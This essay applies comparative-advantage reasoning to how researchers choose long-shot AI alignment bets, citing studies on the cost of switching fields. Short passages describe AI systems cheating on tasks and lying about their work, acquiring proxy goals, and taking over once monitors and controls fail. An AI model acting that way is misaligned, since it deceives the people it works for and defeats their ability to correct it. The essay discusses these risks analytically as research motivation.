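# Comparative advantage and the choice of long-shot AI alignment research

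## The argument for making long-shot alignment bets in one's own field

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. For today's chatbots and coding agents, much of the work is stopping them from cheating on tasks or lying about what they did. Superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, would be harder to align because people would struggle to tell its good work from bad.

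Some researchers expect the usual methods to fail in that harder case, so they look to long shots, research programmes that probably won't work but would solve much of the problem if they did. People who join them are often advised to choose the long shot closest to their own training. This advice draws on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should take the task for which they give up least. It also diversifies the research, since a logician, a neuroscientist and a geometer who all follow it will work on different things.

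### Mainstream alignment work

Mainstream alignment work consists of training, testing and inspecting today's large neural networks, mostly at or near the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he roughly described the companies' plan. They train a model's character so that it tends to behave well in general. They add scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise the training of other AI systems on work too complex for people to check directly. Then they closely monitor the models' outputs and internal workings, and try to stamp out bad behaviour as they catch it. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

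Estimates of how many people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI differ, mainly because people disagree about whether research on current models will carry over to stronger ones. A June 2026 post, *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, lists two small research organisations, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. One reply put the figure at a few hundred. Its writer included people who study current models, expecting many of their techniques and lessons to carry over.

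### Why some researchers expect it to fail

The bleakest argument is in *The Problem* (2025), by the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the subject for two decades. They start with how developers make modern AI, using a learning algorithm that adjusts a vast network until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the system should think, and engineers cannot tell from the resulting network why it makes a given choice.

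Training of this kind rewards a system's behavior but doesn't determine its goals. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AI systems to pick up similar stand-ins for the goals their developers intended, and expects the mismatch to show only once the systems are very capable. Developers fix today's models by letting them fail and trying again, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might not allow a second try. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

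Irving is less certain, but he too expects something to change once AI passes human level. He gives the example of a Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength. It learns bad habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. People who grade an AI's work are in the same position as the weak opponent once the AI surpasses them. Irving also points out that developers who botch the training of a capability get a weak model, notice it and fix it, whereas if they botch the alignment of a model past human level, it may take over before anyone can correct the error.

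Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers a more moderate number. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He has a particular failure in mind for each main type of research:

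- Some researchers study how training produces misbehaviour, so that they can adjust the training. This fails if very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details.
- Others build monitoring and controls to block a takeover attempt. This fails once people cannot recognise a malicious act even when somebody points it out to them.
- Others try to detect misalignment. Detection helps only if developers have a good response available, and they may not.

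Some researchers think mainstream alignment work is going well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models gain a good understanding of human values from their training text, and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to learn from many failures. Both are real changes from what people feared in the 2010s. But the evidence comes from models that people can still largely supervise, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" for that reason.

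### Why poor odds make long shots attractive

Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) uses a card game to explain why pessimism can favor long shots. A Magic: The Gathering player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play for one of them to turn up, even if that is unlikely. By the same logic, a small chance of a full solution is worth pursuing over a small improvement to a method that will fail anyway, because that improvement has no value.

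The estimated value of a long shot depends heavily on how likely one thinks mainstream research is to fail. Suppose a long shot has a 10% chance of working, whether or not the mainstream succeeds, and matters only if the mainstream fails. Someone who puts the chance of mainstream failure at 25% would give the long shot a 2.5% chance (0.25 × 0.10) of being both needed and successful. Someone who puts it at 90% would get 9%, and so value the same research programme 3.6 times as highly.

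A moonshot is a research programme that has a small chance of success but would solve much of alignment if it worked. ARC's programme is a good example, and Christiano presents it as a backup plan in case existing methods stop working. ARC aims to find explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train on those predictions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He expects its next few years of work to cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. This effect is much smaller than the figures in the toy calculation, partly because he counts only the difference that ARC's own work makes, and partly because success would reduce the risk without removing it.

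Pessimism alone does not settle the choice. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle scale but that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his. The card-game logic can also support the opposite choice. If hard alignment would mean humanity is doomed, perhaps everyone should act as though alignment were easy and do mainstream work. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* rejects that conclusion, but it rightly proposes multiplying the probability of each case by how much a person can achieve in it. A long-shot project is worth pursuing only if it has some real chance of working in the hard case.

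Ladish's warning against staking everything on one clever scheme applies especially to specialists, for whom the most convenient scheme is the one they already know how to carry out. He says that a player with no outs should look for some, which might take up most of the time. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, complains that most of the field already chooses problems because they are easy rather than because they are plausible bottlenecks. Choosing a problem because it suits one's tools can be a version of the same mistake.

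### The argument in premises

For example, specialists in formal methods prove mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, and they hope to do this for the outputs of AI systems. Neuroscientists study how brains generate behaviour and motives, and hope that some of their findings will apply to machines. Mathematicians look for a theory of how neural networks learn and how trained networks will behave in unfamiliar situations.

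People do choose this way. In 2023 AE Studio, a software consultancy whose neuroscientists and data scientists had worked on brain-computer interfaces, announced that it was assembling a team to apply that experience to neglected alignment research. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post to work on alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how statistical models learn.

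The argument for doing as they did runs as follows.

1. Every moonshot has low odds of success.
2. Expertise raises a person's contribution, meaning how much that person improves a bet's chances by joining it.
3. Switching fields is costly.
4. Experts differ in field.

**Conclusion A:** each expert does best by taking the moonshot in their own field.

**Conclusion B** is that the alignment field ends up with a diversified portfolio, where "portfolio" means all the bets the field is making at one time, judged together.

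Conclusion A concerns one person and rests on the first three premises. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because one chance in ten and one chance in a thousand are both low odds. If the longer odds were in an expert's own field, the expert would need to be roughly a hundred times as useful there to make up the difference. The premise supports A only if the available moonshots are about equally unlikely, or if the gain from expertise is very large.

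Conclusion B is about the whole set of bets, and it can be false when A is true. Suppose thirty experts follow the advice and twenty-six of them are mathematicians. Each may have chosen correctly, but alignment still has twenty-six people on mathematical bets and four on everything else. Or suppose the thirty divide evenly between mathematics, neuroscience and formal methods, but all their bets depend on AI companies accepting a slower product. If the companies refuse, all the bets fail together, however different the research looked, even though no expert made a personal mistake. The fourth premise guarantees some variety in what people do, but B requires a good deal more.

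### Irving's case for outside expertise

Irving made the fullest recent case for bringing specialists from other fields into alignment in a keynote at the Alignment Conference on 28 October 2025. Edmund Lau and several colleagues wrote it up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026). AISI and the research group FAR.AI organised the conference as part of the Alignment Project, which funds alignment work across many disciplines.

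Irving's argument starts from how little work people have done on alignment. He estimates a few thousand person-years in total, most of it on a handful of approaches. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update had a similar impression, and guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds. Irving reasons that because so few approaches have had a serious trial, a new one may be more likely to transform the problem than it would be in a mature field.

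Irving draws his evidence that single ideas can do this from theoretical computer science. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, grew from the realisation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but very hard to reverse. His other example is the PCP theorem, which shows that a checker can test a suitably written proof by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. These cases are striking, but they are selected successes from a discipline whose problems have exact definitions, and Irving concedes that alignment's core concepts are still fuzzy.

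Irving's remedy is to write problems down in the language of each discipline and to state what each formulation captures and misses. A complexity theorist who can do little with a request to make AI trustworthy can make progress on whether a judge with little computing power will reach the right answer when two much stronger debaters argue in front of it. Irving wants more of these simplified models, which isolate one feature of the problem so that researchers can prove things about it and then check whether the insight holds in real systems.

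Irving also doubts that one new idea will be enough. Oversight based only on an AI's outputs can miss failures that researchers might catch by looking inside the network, but methods for looking inside still need human judgements about which outputs are good. The value of one specialist's success may therefore depend on whether someone else has developed a method that complements it. Irving accepts that there is "a real chance that none of the bets work out." He would still count solid evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result, because governments and companies could act on it.

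All this supports recruiting researchers from new disciplines. Irving lists complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists as people who might see structure that alignment researchers have missed. He does not claim that every expert should stay in their own field, or that the result would be a good spread of bets if everyone did.

Irving's new organisation deliberately spreads its bets across fields. He and his colleagues launched it in June 2026 as Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. They described its work as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". It began with learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, model personas, philosophy and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act). The initial list does not include neuroscience or formal methods, though Irving invites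 people to pitch other areas. The funder Coefficient Giving has since committed $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments, where few people have their knowledge. The companies employ so many safety researchers that each one adds less. In his experience, these researchers reason that they must continue with a particular agenda because nobody else is pursuing it. He would rather they thought of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, whose colleagues would take on some of their work if they left. He says the result would probably be bad if they all left at once, but each researcher is deciding only whether to leave themselves.

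## How to calculate comparative advantage between research bets

Experts who apply comparative advantage properly may find that they should leave the field they are best in. Whether they should depends on who else is available and what those people could do instead.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The idea comes from David Ricardo's *On Foreign Trade* (1817), a chapter of his book on political economy. Ricardo imagines that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 men to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it needs less labour than England to make each. Ricardo still concludes that Portugal should make wine and buy its cloth from England.

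The 90 Portuguese workers who make a batch of cloth could have made 1.125 batches of wine instead, while the 100 English workers could have made only 0.83. England gives up less wine per batch of cloth than Portugal does, so it has a comparative advantage in cloth. The two countries need 390 workers in total if each makes one batch of each good, but only 360 if England makes two batches of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine.

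In a footnote, Ricardo applies the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Suppose the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a week, so the faster man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each pair of shoes he makes, the faster man gives up 0.9 of a hat, while the slower man gives up a whole hat. The faster man should therefore make shoes and the slower man hats. In general, people have a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less of what they could contribute elsewhere than others would to produce the same amount.

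Ricardo's result holds only if people want both cloth and wine, and if capital and workers stay in their own country. He writes that if England's cloth industry could move to Portugal, it would be better to make both goods there. Researchers can move between fields, though not easily, so the first condition matters more for them. For two research bets, the question is whether alignment needs people on both or whether everyone could usefully join the same one.

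### Two researchers and two bets

Ada and Ben are choosing between a formal-methods bet, F, and a neuroscience bet, N. Ada, a formal-methods expert who also knows a good deal of neuroscience, would raise F's chance of success by 0.6 percentage points or N's by 0.5. Ben, a neuroscientist, would raise F's by 0.1 or N's by 0.3. If both join the same bet, some of their work overlaps, so we assume the smaller contribution counts for half. We also assume that success on either bet would be equally valuable and that the bets are independent. Adding the contributions is then accurate enough, because the chances are so small.

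If Ada takes F and Ben takes N, together they add 0.9 points. If they swap, they add 0.6. So Ada should stay in her own field, even though she is better than Ben at both bets.

Suppose Ada works with Dev instead of Ben. Dev is a second formal-methods expert, who would add 0.5 on F but only 0.1 on N. Together, Ada and Dev add 1.0 if Ada takes N and Dev takes F, 0.7 if they swap, and 0.85 if both work on F.

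| Who works where | Ada with Ben | Ada with Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ada on F, colleague on N | **0.9** | 0.7 |
| Ada on N, colleague on F | 0.6 | **1.0** |
| Both on F | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Both on N | 0.65 | 0.55 |

With Dev as her colleague, Ada should move from F to N, even though F is her best field and she is better at it than he is. The move lowers her own contribution by 0.1 points, whereas it would lower Dev's by 0.4. Ada's abilities are the same in both columns, and only her colleague differs.

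*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term "single-player advantage" for what someone would choose if they ignored their colleagues. Ada's is F, whoever she works with. People who say they are following their comparative advantage into their own field have often worked out only their single-player advantage.

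Ada can reach the right answer without planning for the whole team if she knows what Dev will do. If he will work on F, she adds 0.35 points by joining him (0.85 minus the 0.5 he would add alone) and 0.5 by taking N. She needs to compare those two numbers, rather than 0.6 and 0.5.

### When contributions simply add up

Suppose instead that a second person on a bet adds as much as they would have added alone. Ada and Dev would then contribute 1.1 points by both working on F, compared with 1.0 by splitting up. Ada would choose F because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and she wouldn't need to consider Dev. If contributions add up without limit, comparative advantage is irrelevant, and each person should work where their own contribution is largest.

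80,000 Hours illustrates this with two people choosing between research and outreach. Carlie would produce 2 units of value in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If outreach has room for both, they should both do it, for a total of 11. If each role needs only one person and a second adds nothing, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8. Dave does research in this case even though he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than he is at outreach.

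Most real cases fall between these two. In Ada and Dev's case, splitting up is better if the second person on F keeps less than 80% of their solo contribution, since 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The choice therefore depends heavily on how crowded a bet is. 80,000 Hours tentatively suggests that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, where one more person hardly changes the value of the next. Many alignment moonshots have only a handful of people, so a newcomer could change that value noticeably. But a bet with three people on it may still have plenty of work for a fourth.

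A second person might add more than the first. Some research programmes achieve little until several people work on them, because one person has to build the tools and another has to check the proofs. 80,000 Hours works through a case where value rises with the square of the talent in each role, and finds that both people should join the same role. In a field full of one-person projects, this could be a good reason for Ada to join Dev rather than start something new.

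The opposite happens when two bets depend on each other. A formal proof is only as useful as the specification it is about. If F needs a specification of human motives that only N could supply, two people working on F and nobody on N would achieve nothing. Economists call such inputs complementary, and this complementarity makes comparative advantage matter even if neither bet gets crowded.

### Coordinating without trade or prices

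Portugal buys English cloth because it is cheap relative to wine, and doesn't need to know how many workers an English vineyard requires. Both countries gain from the exchange, so England doesn't have to care about Portugal's welfare to take part.

Researchers who share a goal don't need to exchange anything. If Ada wants alignment solved, she gains nothing from personal credit for F's success, and Dev owes her nothing for taking N. But they lack the information that prices would provide. Salaries and grants don't reliably rise when a bet is short of neuroscientists, so Ada has to find out some other way who else might take each bet and how good they would be at it.

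Comparative advantage is easiest to calculate for people who know each other and are choosing between the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, considered which of them should run the organisation and which should take a well-paid job and donate to it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, so Todd ran it, even though earning money might have been his best option if he had been deciding alone.

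Researchers rarely know enough to calculate their comparative advantage exactly, because they would need to know how well other people, including people they have never met, suit every option. Judging how well they themselves suit formal methods takes only a rough idea of where they stand in that field. 80,000 Hours recommends starting from the single-player answer (the best option if other people's choices are ignored) and adjusting it only as far as the evidence allows. A hiring manager can supply some of that evidence by saying how good the other candidates are and what they would do if turned down. A funder who sees applications from several fields may know more than any of the applicants. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (West, 2022) advises people to apply for jobs and let the employer compare them with the other candidates, rather than guess.

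Guessing at comparative advantage can leave important work undone. In *Some stories about comparative advantage*, Kuhn (2014) wondered why the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, could not find enough staff even though many people in its movement supported it. One explanation he considered was that everyone thought the work was valuable but assumed it was someone else's comparative advantage. A long-shot project outside every applicant's specialty could go unstaffed for the same reason.

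People also compare themselves with the wrong group. D_M_x (2018), in *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, points out that friends tend to resemble one another. A mathematician whose friends are all better mathematicians might conclude that mathematics is not their comparative advantage, even though hardly anyone else in alignment could do the mathematics. For Ada, the relevant group is everyone who might realistically join F or N.

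That group changes over time, as a commenter on the same post observed. Suppose Ada moves to N because Dev is her only colleague, and Ben arrives a year later. The three now add 1.15 points, with Ada and Ben on N and Dev on F. They would have added the same amount if Ada had stayed on F with Dev and Ben had worked on N. Her move added 0.15 points before Ben arrived but now adds nothing, even before counting the time and effort she spent retraining. An expert thinking of changing fields permanently should consider who is likely to join over the next several years as well as who is there today.

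Colleagues may also ignore the plan. If Dev insists on working on N, where he adds little, Ada should stay on F, because 0.7 is better than the 0.55 they would get if both worked on N. Her best choice given what others will actually do can differ from her role in the ideal plan. The problem gets harder when many people are choosing at once.

Trade becomes useful again when people disagree about what matters most. D_M_x imagines Allison, who has a PhD in machine learning but cares most about animal suffering, and Bettina, a former farm-animal activist who now cares most about AI. Each would do better work on the other's cause, so both would get more of what they want by swapping. Two alignment researchers with opposite views about F and N could swap in the same way. D_M_x concedes that explicit swaps are rarely practical, and people may struggle to stay motivated for years on work they think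 is second best.

### The break-even rule

An expert who knows little about other people's plans can still compare their own options. 80,000 Hours approximates someone's impact in a role by multiplying how valuable the role is in general by how well the person suits it. For a research bet the corresponding quantities are promise and skill. Promise is the chance that the bet succeeds if enough skilled people work on it, whoever they are. Skill here means the share of that chance that one person would supply by joining. So:

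personal contribution = promise × skill

The expert should stay if this product is larger in their own field than elsewhere:

promise of own field's bet × own skill > promise elsewhere × skill elsewhere

Dividing both sides by skill elsewhere and by the promise of the bet in one's own field gives the break-even rule. Stay if

own skill ÷ skill elsewhere > promise elsewhere ÷ promise of own field's bet

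Here "own skill" means skill in one's own field. An expert who would be five times as useful in their own field as in another should stay unless the bet in the other field is more than five times as promising.

Ada's figures could have come from estimates like these. She gives F a 4% chance of success if enough good people work on it, and thinks she would supply 15% of what it needs, so her contribution would be 0.6 percentage points. She gives N a 10% chance and thinks she would supply 5% of what it needs, so her contribution there would be 0.5 points. Her skill ratio of 3 is higher than the promise ratio of 2.5, so she stays on F if she has no colleagues to consider. If Dev is already on F, she should lower her estimate of her contribution there to 0.35 points, and the comparison then favours N.

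Neither ratio is enough by itself. West describes job applicants who think they should keep optimising their company's obscure database because they are the best in the world at it. Their skill ratio is enormous, but if nobody working on the problem they care about needs that database, the promise of staying is zero, and their skill can't make up for that.

Ada's options elsewhere should include mainstream alignment work and policy work, as well as other moonshots. To compare them she needs a common unit, such as percentage points of reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose success on F would prevent catastrophe in half the cases where mainstream methods fail, and make no difference otherwise. Her 0.6 points on F would then lower the risk by 0.3 points multiplied by the chance that mainstream methods fail. Suppose also that in a mainstream job she would lower the risk by 0.2 points if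 mainstream methods can work and by nothing if they can't. In a government job she would lower it by 0.1 points either way. The table gives the results for two views of how likely mainstream methods are to fail.

| Ada's options | 25% chance that mainstream methods fail | 90% chance that they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet F | 0.075 | **0.27** |
| Mainstream work | **0.15** | 0.02 |
| Policy work | 0.10 | 0.10 |

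These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. At 25%, Ada should take the mainstream job, and F is the worst of the three options, though it still beats N. At 90%, F is her best option by a wide margin. An expert who compares only moonshots could therefore pick the best one when a different kind of work would be better. Policy work comes second in both cases, but someone who, like MIRI's leaders, expects catastrophe unless governments intervene would give it a much higher figure.

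### Why estimates of promise are the weakest input

Researchers can get some evidence about their skill from past work, colleagues and trying a project in another field for a few months. They have much less evidence about promise, since no alignment moonshot has yet succeeded and most have barely started. Estimates of promise could easily differ tenfold. Ada's decision would change if she lowered F's promise from 4% to 3%, because her contribution there would fall to 0.45 points.

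Specialists usually know the most about a bet in their field, but they also have the most reason to overrate it. If formal methods turn out to be central to alignment, Ada's training becomes more valuable, her colleagues become important and she doesn't have to start again. Even if she is honest, she may find arguments for F easier to believe.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. A 2013 draft by Li describes the bias as favouring that area. Overall, the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so excluding the experts could have made funding decisions worse.

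Some specialists may instead be too pessimistic about their own methods because they know the weak points. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers gave harsher evaluations when their own work was intellectually closer to the applicant's.

Ada should therefore take formal-methods experts seriously about F, without assuming that their estimate is too high by a fixed amount. But grant reviewers mostly judge other people's proposals, whereas she is judging where to spend her own career. Her expertise also helps her more in choosing between two formal-methods projects than in choosing between F and N, because comparing F with N requires an equally well-informed estimate of N, which she is unlikely to have.

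#### The streetlight objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks a bias of this sort has shaped the whole field. *The Field of AI Alignment* uses the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. On Wentworth's account, researchers flinch away from the hard parts of alignment, settle on something easier, and then find a story about why it will help. This can happen even if they are hardworking and honest, because tractable problems produce results, and results bring encouragement and more people.

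Experts' training can draw them to problems in their own field because they can see how to make progress there, even when a solution is more likely to lie elsewhere. Some weight for tractability is still reasonable, since a problem that nobody can make progress on offers little chance of success, and expertise is a real advantage if the solution might lie within the expert's field. But Ada's skill already includes her ability to make progress on F, so if she also rates F as more promising because she can see how to make progress on it, she counts the same advantage twice.

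Wentworth's critics reply that simplified problems can isolate real features of hard ones. Irving's example of a weak judge and two strong debaters leaves out almost everything about a real AI system, but it keeps the judge's weakness, which is what makes supervising superhuman AI difficult.

This is a good defence of simplification in general, but each model still needs its own justification. One commenter turned Wentworth's charge against theoretical work, complaining that it gives claims about the real world mathematical precision while assuming away the messy details that would test them. That complaint applies to bets from mathematics and formal methods at least as much as to experiments on current models. To answer it for F, Ada would have to say which feature of the hard problem her simplified version keeps, and what result in a real system would show she had left out something essential.

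Another reply is that nobody knows which research will solve alignment. When OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing short, odd articles in 2019, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether predicting text was a step towards general AI or an amusing dead end. Research into the inner workings of neural networks might be in a similar position now. This uncertainty gives Wentworth less reason to be confident that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, but it gives experts no reason to think that their own specialty is the right one.

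People also disagree about who could work on the hard parts of alignment. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. Some commenters doubted that the work requires that kind of ability. One suggested that a reasonably but not exceptionally clever person might succeed with creativity, independence, unusual drive and a willingness to spend years without visible results. If so, much of what makes Ada useful would carry over to N, her skill ratio would be closer to 1, and the promise of each bet would matter even more.

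Before thinking about her own abilities, Ada could write down what would have to be true for F to prevent a catastrophe, and do the same for N. She could then ask a neuroscientist and someone from neither field to estimate both. The estimates will still be rough, but she only needs to know which side of the break-even point they fall on. With a skill ratio of 3, she can ignore a dispute over whether N is equally promising or twice as promising, since she would stay in F either way. She does need to resolve a dispute over whether N is twice or ten times as promising, because she should switch if it is ten.

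## What expertise is worth and what switching fields costs

To use the break-even rule, experts need some idea of how much less useful they would be in another field. Nobody has measured this for alignment, but several groups have studied scientists who moved away from their earlier work. They mostly find that the further a scientist moves, the less impact the new work has. This fall in impact is called the pivot penalty.

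### How impact falls with distance

Ryan Hill and colleagues published the largest study of the penalty in *Nature* in 2025, using 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. To measure how far a paper was from its author's earlier work, they counted how often it cited each journal and compared those counts with the author's citations over the previous three years. They treated each set of counts as a vector, with one entry per journal, and defined

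pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

An author's score ranges from 0, for citing the same journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for citing none of the same journals. For patents, the score uses the technology classes of the patents they cite instead of journals.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%. The hit rate was about 7.4% for papers closest to their authors' earlier work and about 2.2% for those furthest from it. The researchers found this penalty for moving away from earlier work in almost every field, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also persists across career stages, in large and small teams, and with or without grant funding.

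Researchers may change direction because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at two kinds of event that researchers did not choose. The first was the retraction of a paper that researchers had been citing. Those who had cited a retracted paper moved further from their earlier work than researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and they produced fewer hits. But a retraction can also damage work already built on the paper, so moving may not explain the whole drop in hits.

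The second was the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from every field into unfamiliar work. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 COVID papers from 2020. These were too new to have many citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal publishes hits. COVID papers did better than other papers at the same distance from their authors' earlier work, presumably because so many people wanted to read about the virus. But among the COVID papers, those whose authors had moved furthest still did worst. In terms of the break-even rule, the pandemic made the topic more promising for everyone, but newcomers from distant fields were still worse at it.

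### Putting the penalty into the break-even rule

The hit rate for the smallest moves is about 3.4 times the rate for the largest (7.4 ÷ 2.2). If an expert were likewise 3.4 times as effective in their own field as in another, they should stay unless a bet in the other field was more than 3.4 times as promising.

That is a substantial advantage, but people often disagree by more than that about how promising a bet is. Someone who thinks another field's moonshot is ten times as promising should switch even if they lose the whole advantage. The figure supports staying when two bets look about equally good, or when one looks twice as good but nobody is very sure.

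The ratio also depends on how much time the expert has left to work. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so the papers of someone who moves and stays in the new field will eventually count as close to their earlier work again. Under the table's assumptions, a researcher who moves has a 2.2% hit rate for three years and then recovers, either fully to 7.4% or only to the 5% average, while one who stays has a rate of 7.4% throughout.

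| Years of work available | Skill ratio with full recovery | Skill ratio with recovery to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The recovery is an assumption, and some of the disadvantage may last longer than three years, because Hill and colleagues also find a penalty when they compare papers with everything their authors have ever published. Still, the table shows why two equally skilled people could make different choices. Someone who expects the decisive alignment work to happen within three years has a much stronger reason to use the skills they already have than someone planning for ten.

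A successful moonshot would be far rarer than a top-5% paper, and the ratio between the two groups' hit rates could be very different at that level. If paper quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for people who stay close and people who move far, the two hit rates imply that the far movers' papers are a little over half a standard deviation worse on average. At a level that only one paper in 10,000 reaches, those who stayed close would then succeed about ten times as often. But if the far movers' papers varied about 40% more in quality and still had a 2.2% hit rate, the two groups would do equally well at that level, and the far movers would do better above it. People considering long shots should therefore care whether changing fields makes results more variable as well as worse on average.

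### Switching at the start of a career

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this for people who changed fields when they started a PhD. They analysed 171,347 applications to a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the PhD programme. The researchers measured the distance between two subjects by comparing the vocabulary of abstracts published in each. The average move was about as far as from physics to astronomy, and about half as far as from psychology to neuroscience.

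Committees were less likely to admit applicants who moved further, even after the researchers accounted for grades, test scores and demographic characteristics. The average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points from a baseline of 15.0%, a relative fall of 5.3%. That is about the same effect as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

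Among the students who enrolled, the average move was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, the rate at which students who haven't yet graduated do so at any given time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, so the difference could be trivial or serious. If the same relationship holds for larger moves, going from psychology to neuroscience would be associated with a hazard about 21% lower.

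These students published about as much as those who had stayed in their subject, and other researchers cited them about as often. This is much better than Hill and colleagues' 2.2% might suggest, but Hill and colleagues look at individual papers soon after a move, whereas Xiang and colleagues follow people with years of training in the new subject. New PhD students also have little expertise to abandon. For someone choosing a doctoral programme, the skill ratio may be close to 1, and the main drawbacks of switching would be a harder application and perhaps a longer degree.

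#### No sign of a larger upper tail

If changing fields were a high-risk, high-reward strategy, people who switched should be unusually common among the best performers, even if their average performance was no higher. Xiang and colleagues checked whether switchers were more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort for publications or citations. None of the three measures of distance showed an advantage in citations. The crudest measure, which records only whether the subject changed, showed a marginally significant advantage in publications, but the two that account for how far people moved did not.

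An expert who wants to take a long shot cannot assume that moving to an unfamiliar field will itself increase the variance of their results. They need some reason to expect their particular combination of skills to be useful there. Physicists did help found molecular biology, and psychologists did change how economists think about decisions, but people remember these cases because they worked, which makes them weak evidence for the common argument in favor of outsiders.

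A method that transforms alignment would be much rarer than a top-20% result, so a few students could have had extraordinary successes without changing the test's results. All the data come from one university, whose admissions committees had already rejected many of the applicants who wanted to change subjects. If the committees chose well, the students they admitted were probably better than average, which would make the true disadvantage of switching larger than the study found.

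Having a recommender who had published in the new field seemed to reduce the admissions penalty by about three quarters. The effect was statistically significant on two of the three measures of distance, but not on the main one. The recommendation may only have reassured the committee, or the applicant may have learned something by working with the recommender. Either way, working with someone in the target field before committing to it takes little time and effort compared with a failed move.

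### Specialising in a new field

In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022) measured how narrowly 29,197 biomedical researchers concentrated on particular topics, and compared the same researchers at different points in their careers. When a person's specialisation was one standard deviation higher, their papers received about 25% more citations each. The gain was as large as 75% early in a career and smaller later on, but it never became a loss. This evidence that specialists do well does not by itself show that nobody should switch fields.

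Yet researchers who changed direction more from one three-year period to the next also received more citations afterwards. The two findings are compatible because the study measures specialization by how concentrated a person's work is, whatever the field. Someone who leaves formal methods for neuroscience and then works on a single question still counts as a specialist, unlike someone who divides each week between three long-shot projects.

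This is a good reason to choose one bet and stay with it for several years. It is weaker evidence about whether to change fields, because the researchers all had at least 100 papers and long, successful careers. Anyone who changed direction and then published little would be missing from the data. The people who did well may also have been unusually good at noticing which topics were about to become popular.

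Physicists show a similar difference between moving once and moving constantly. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) grouped the papers of 3,420 prolific physicists by topic and measured how often each person changed topic from one paper to the next. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less than others at every stage of their careers. The 10% who published the most switched less during their first twelve years or so, but more after that. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switching may make someone look less like a leader in any one subject. If so, part of the lost impact comes from a weaker reputation, and the work itself may be just as good.

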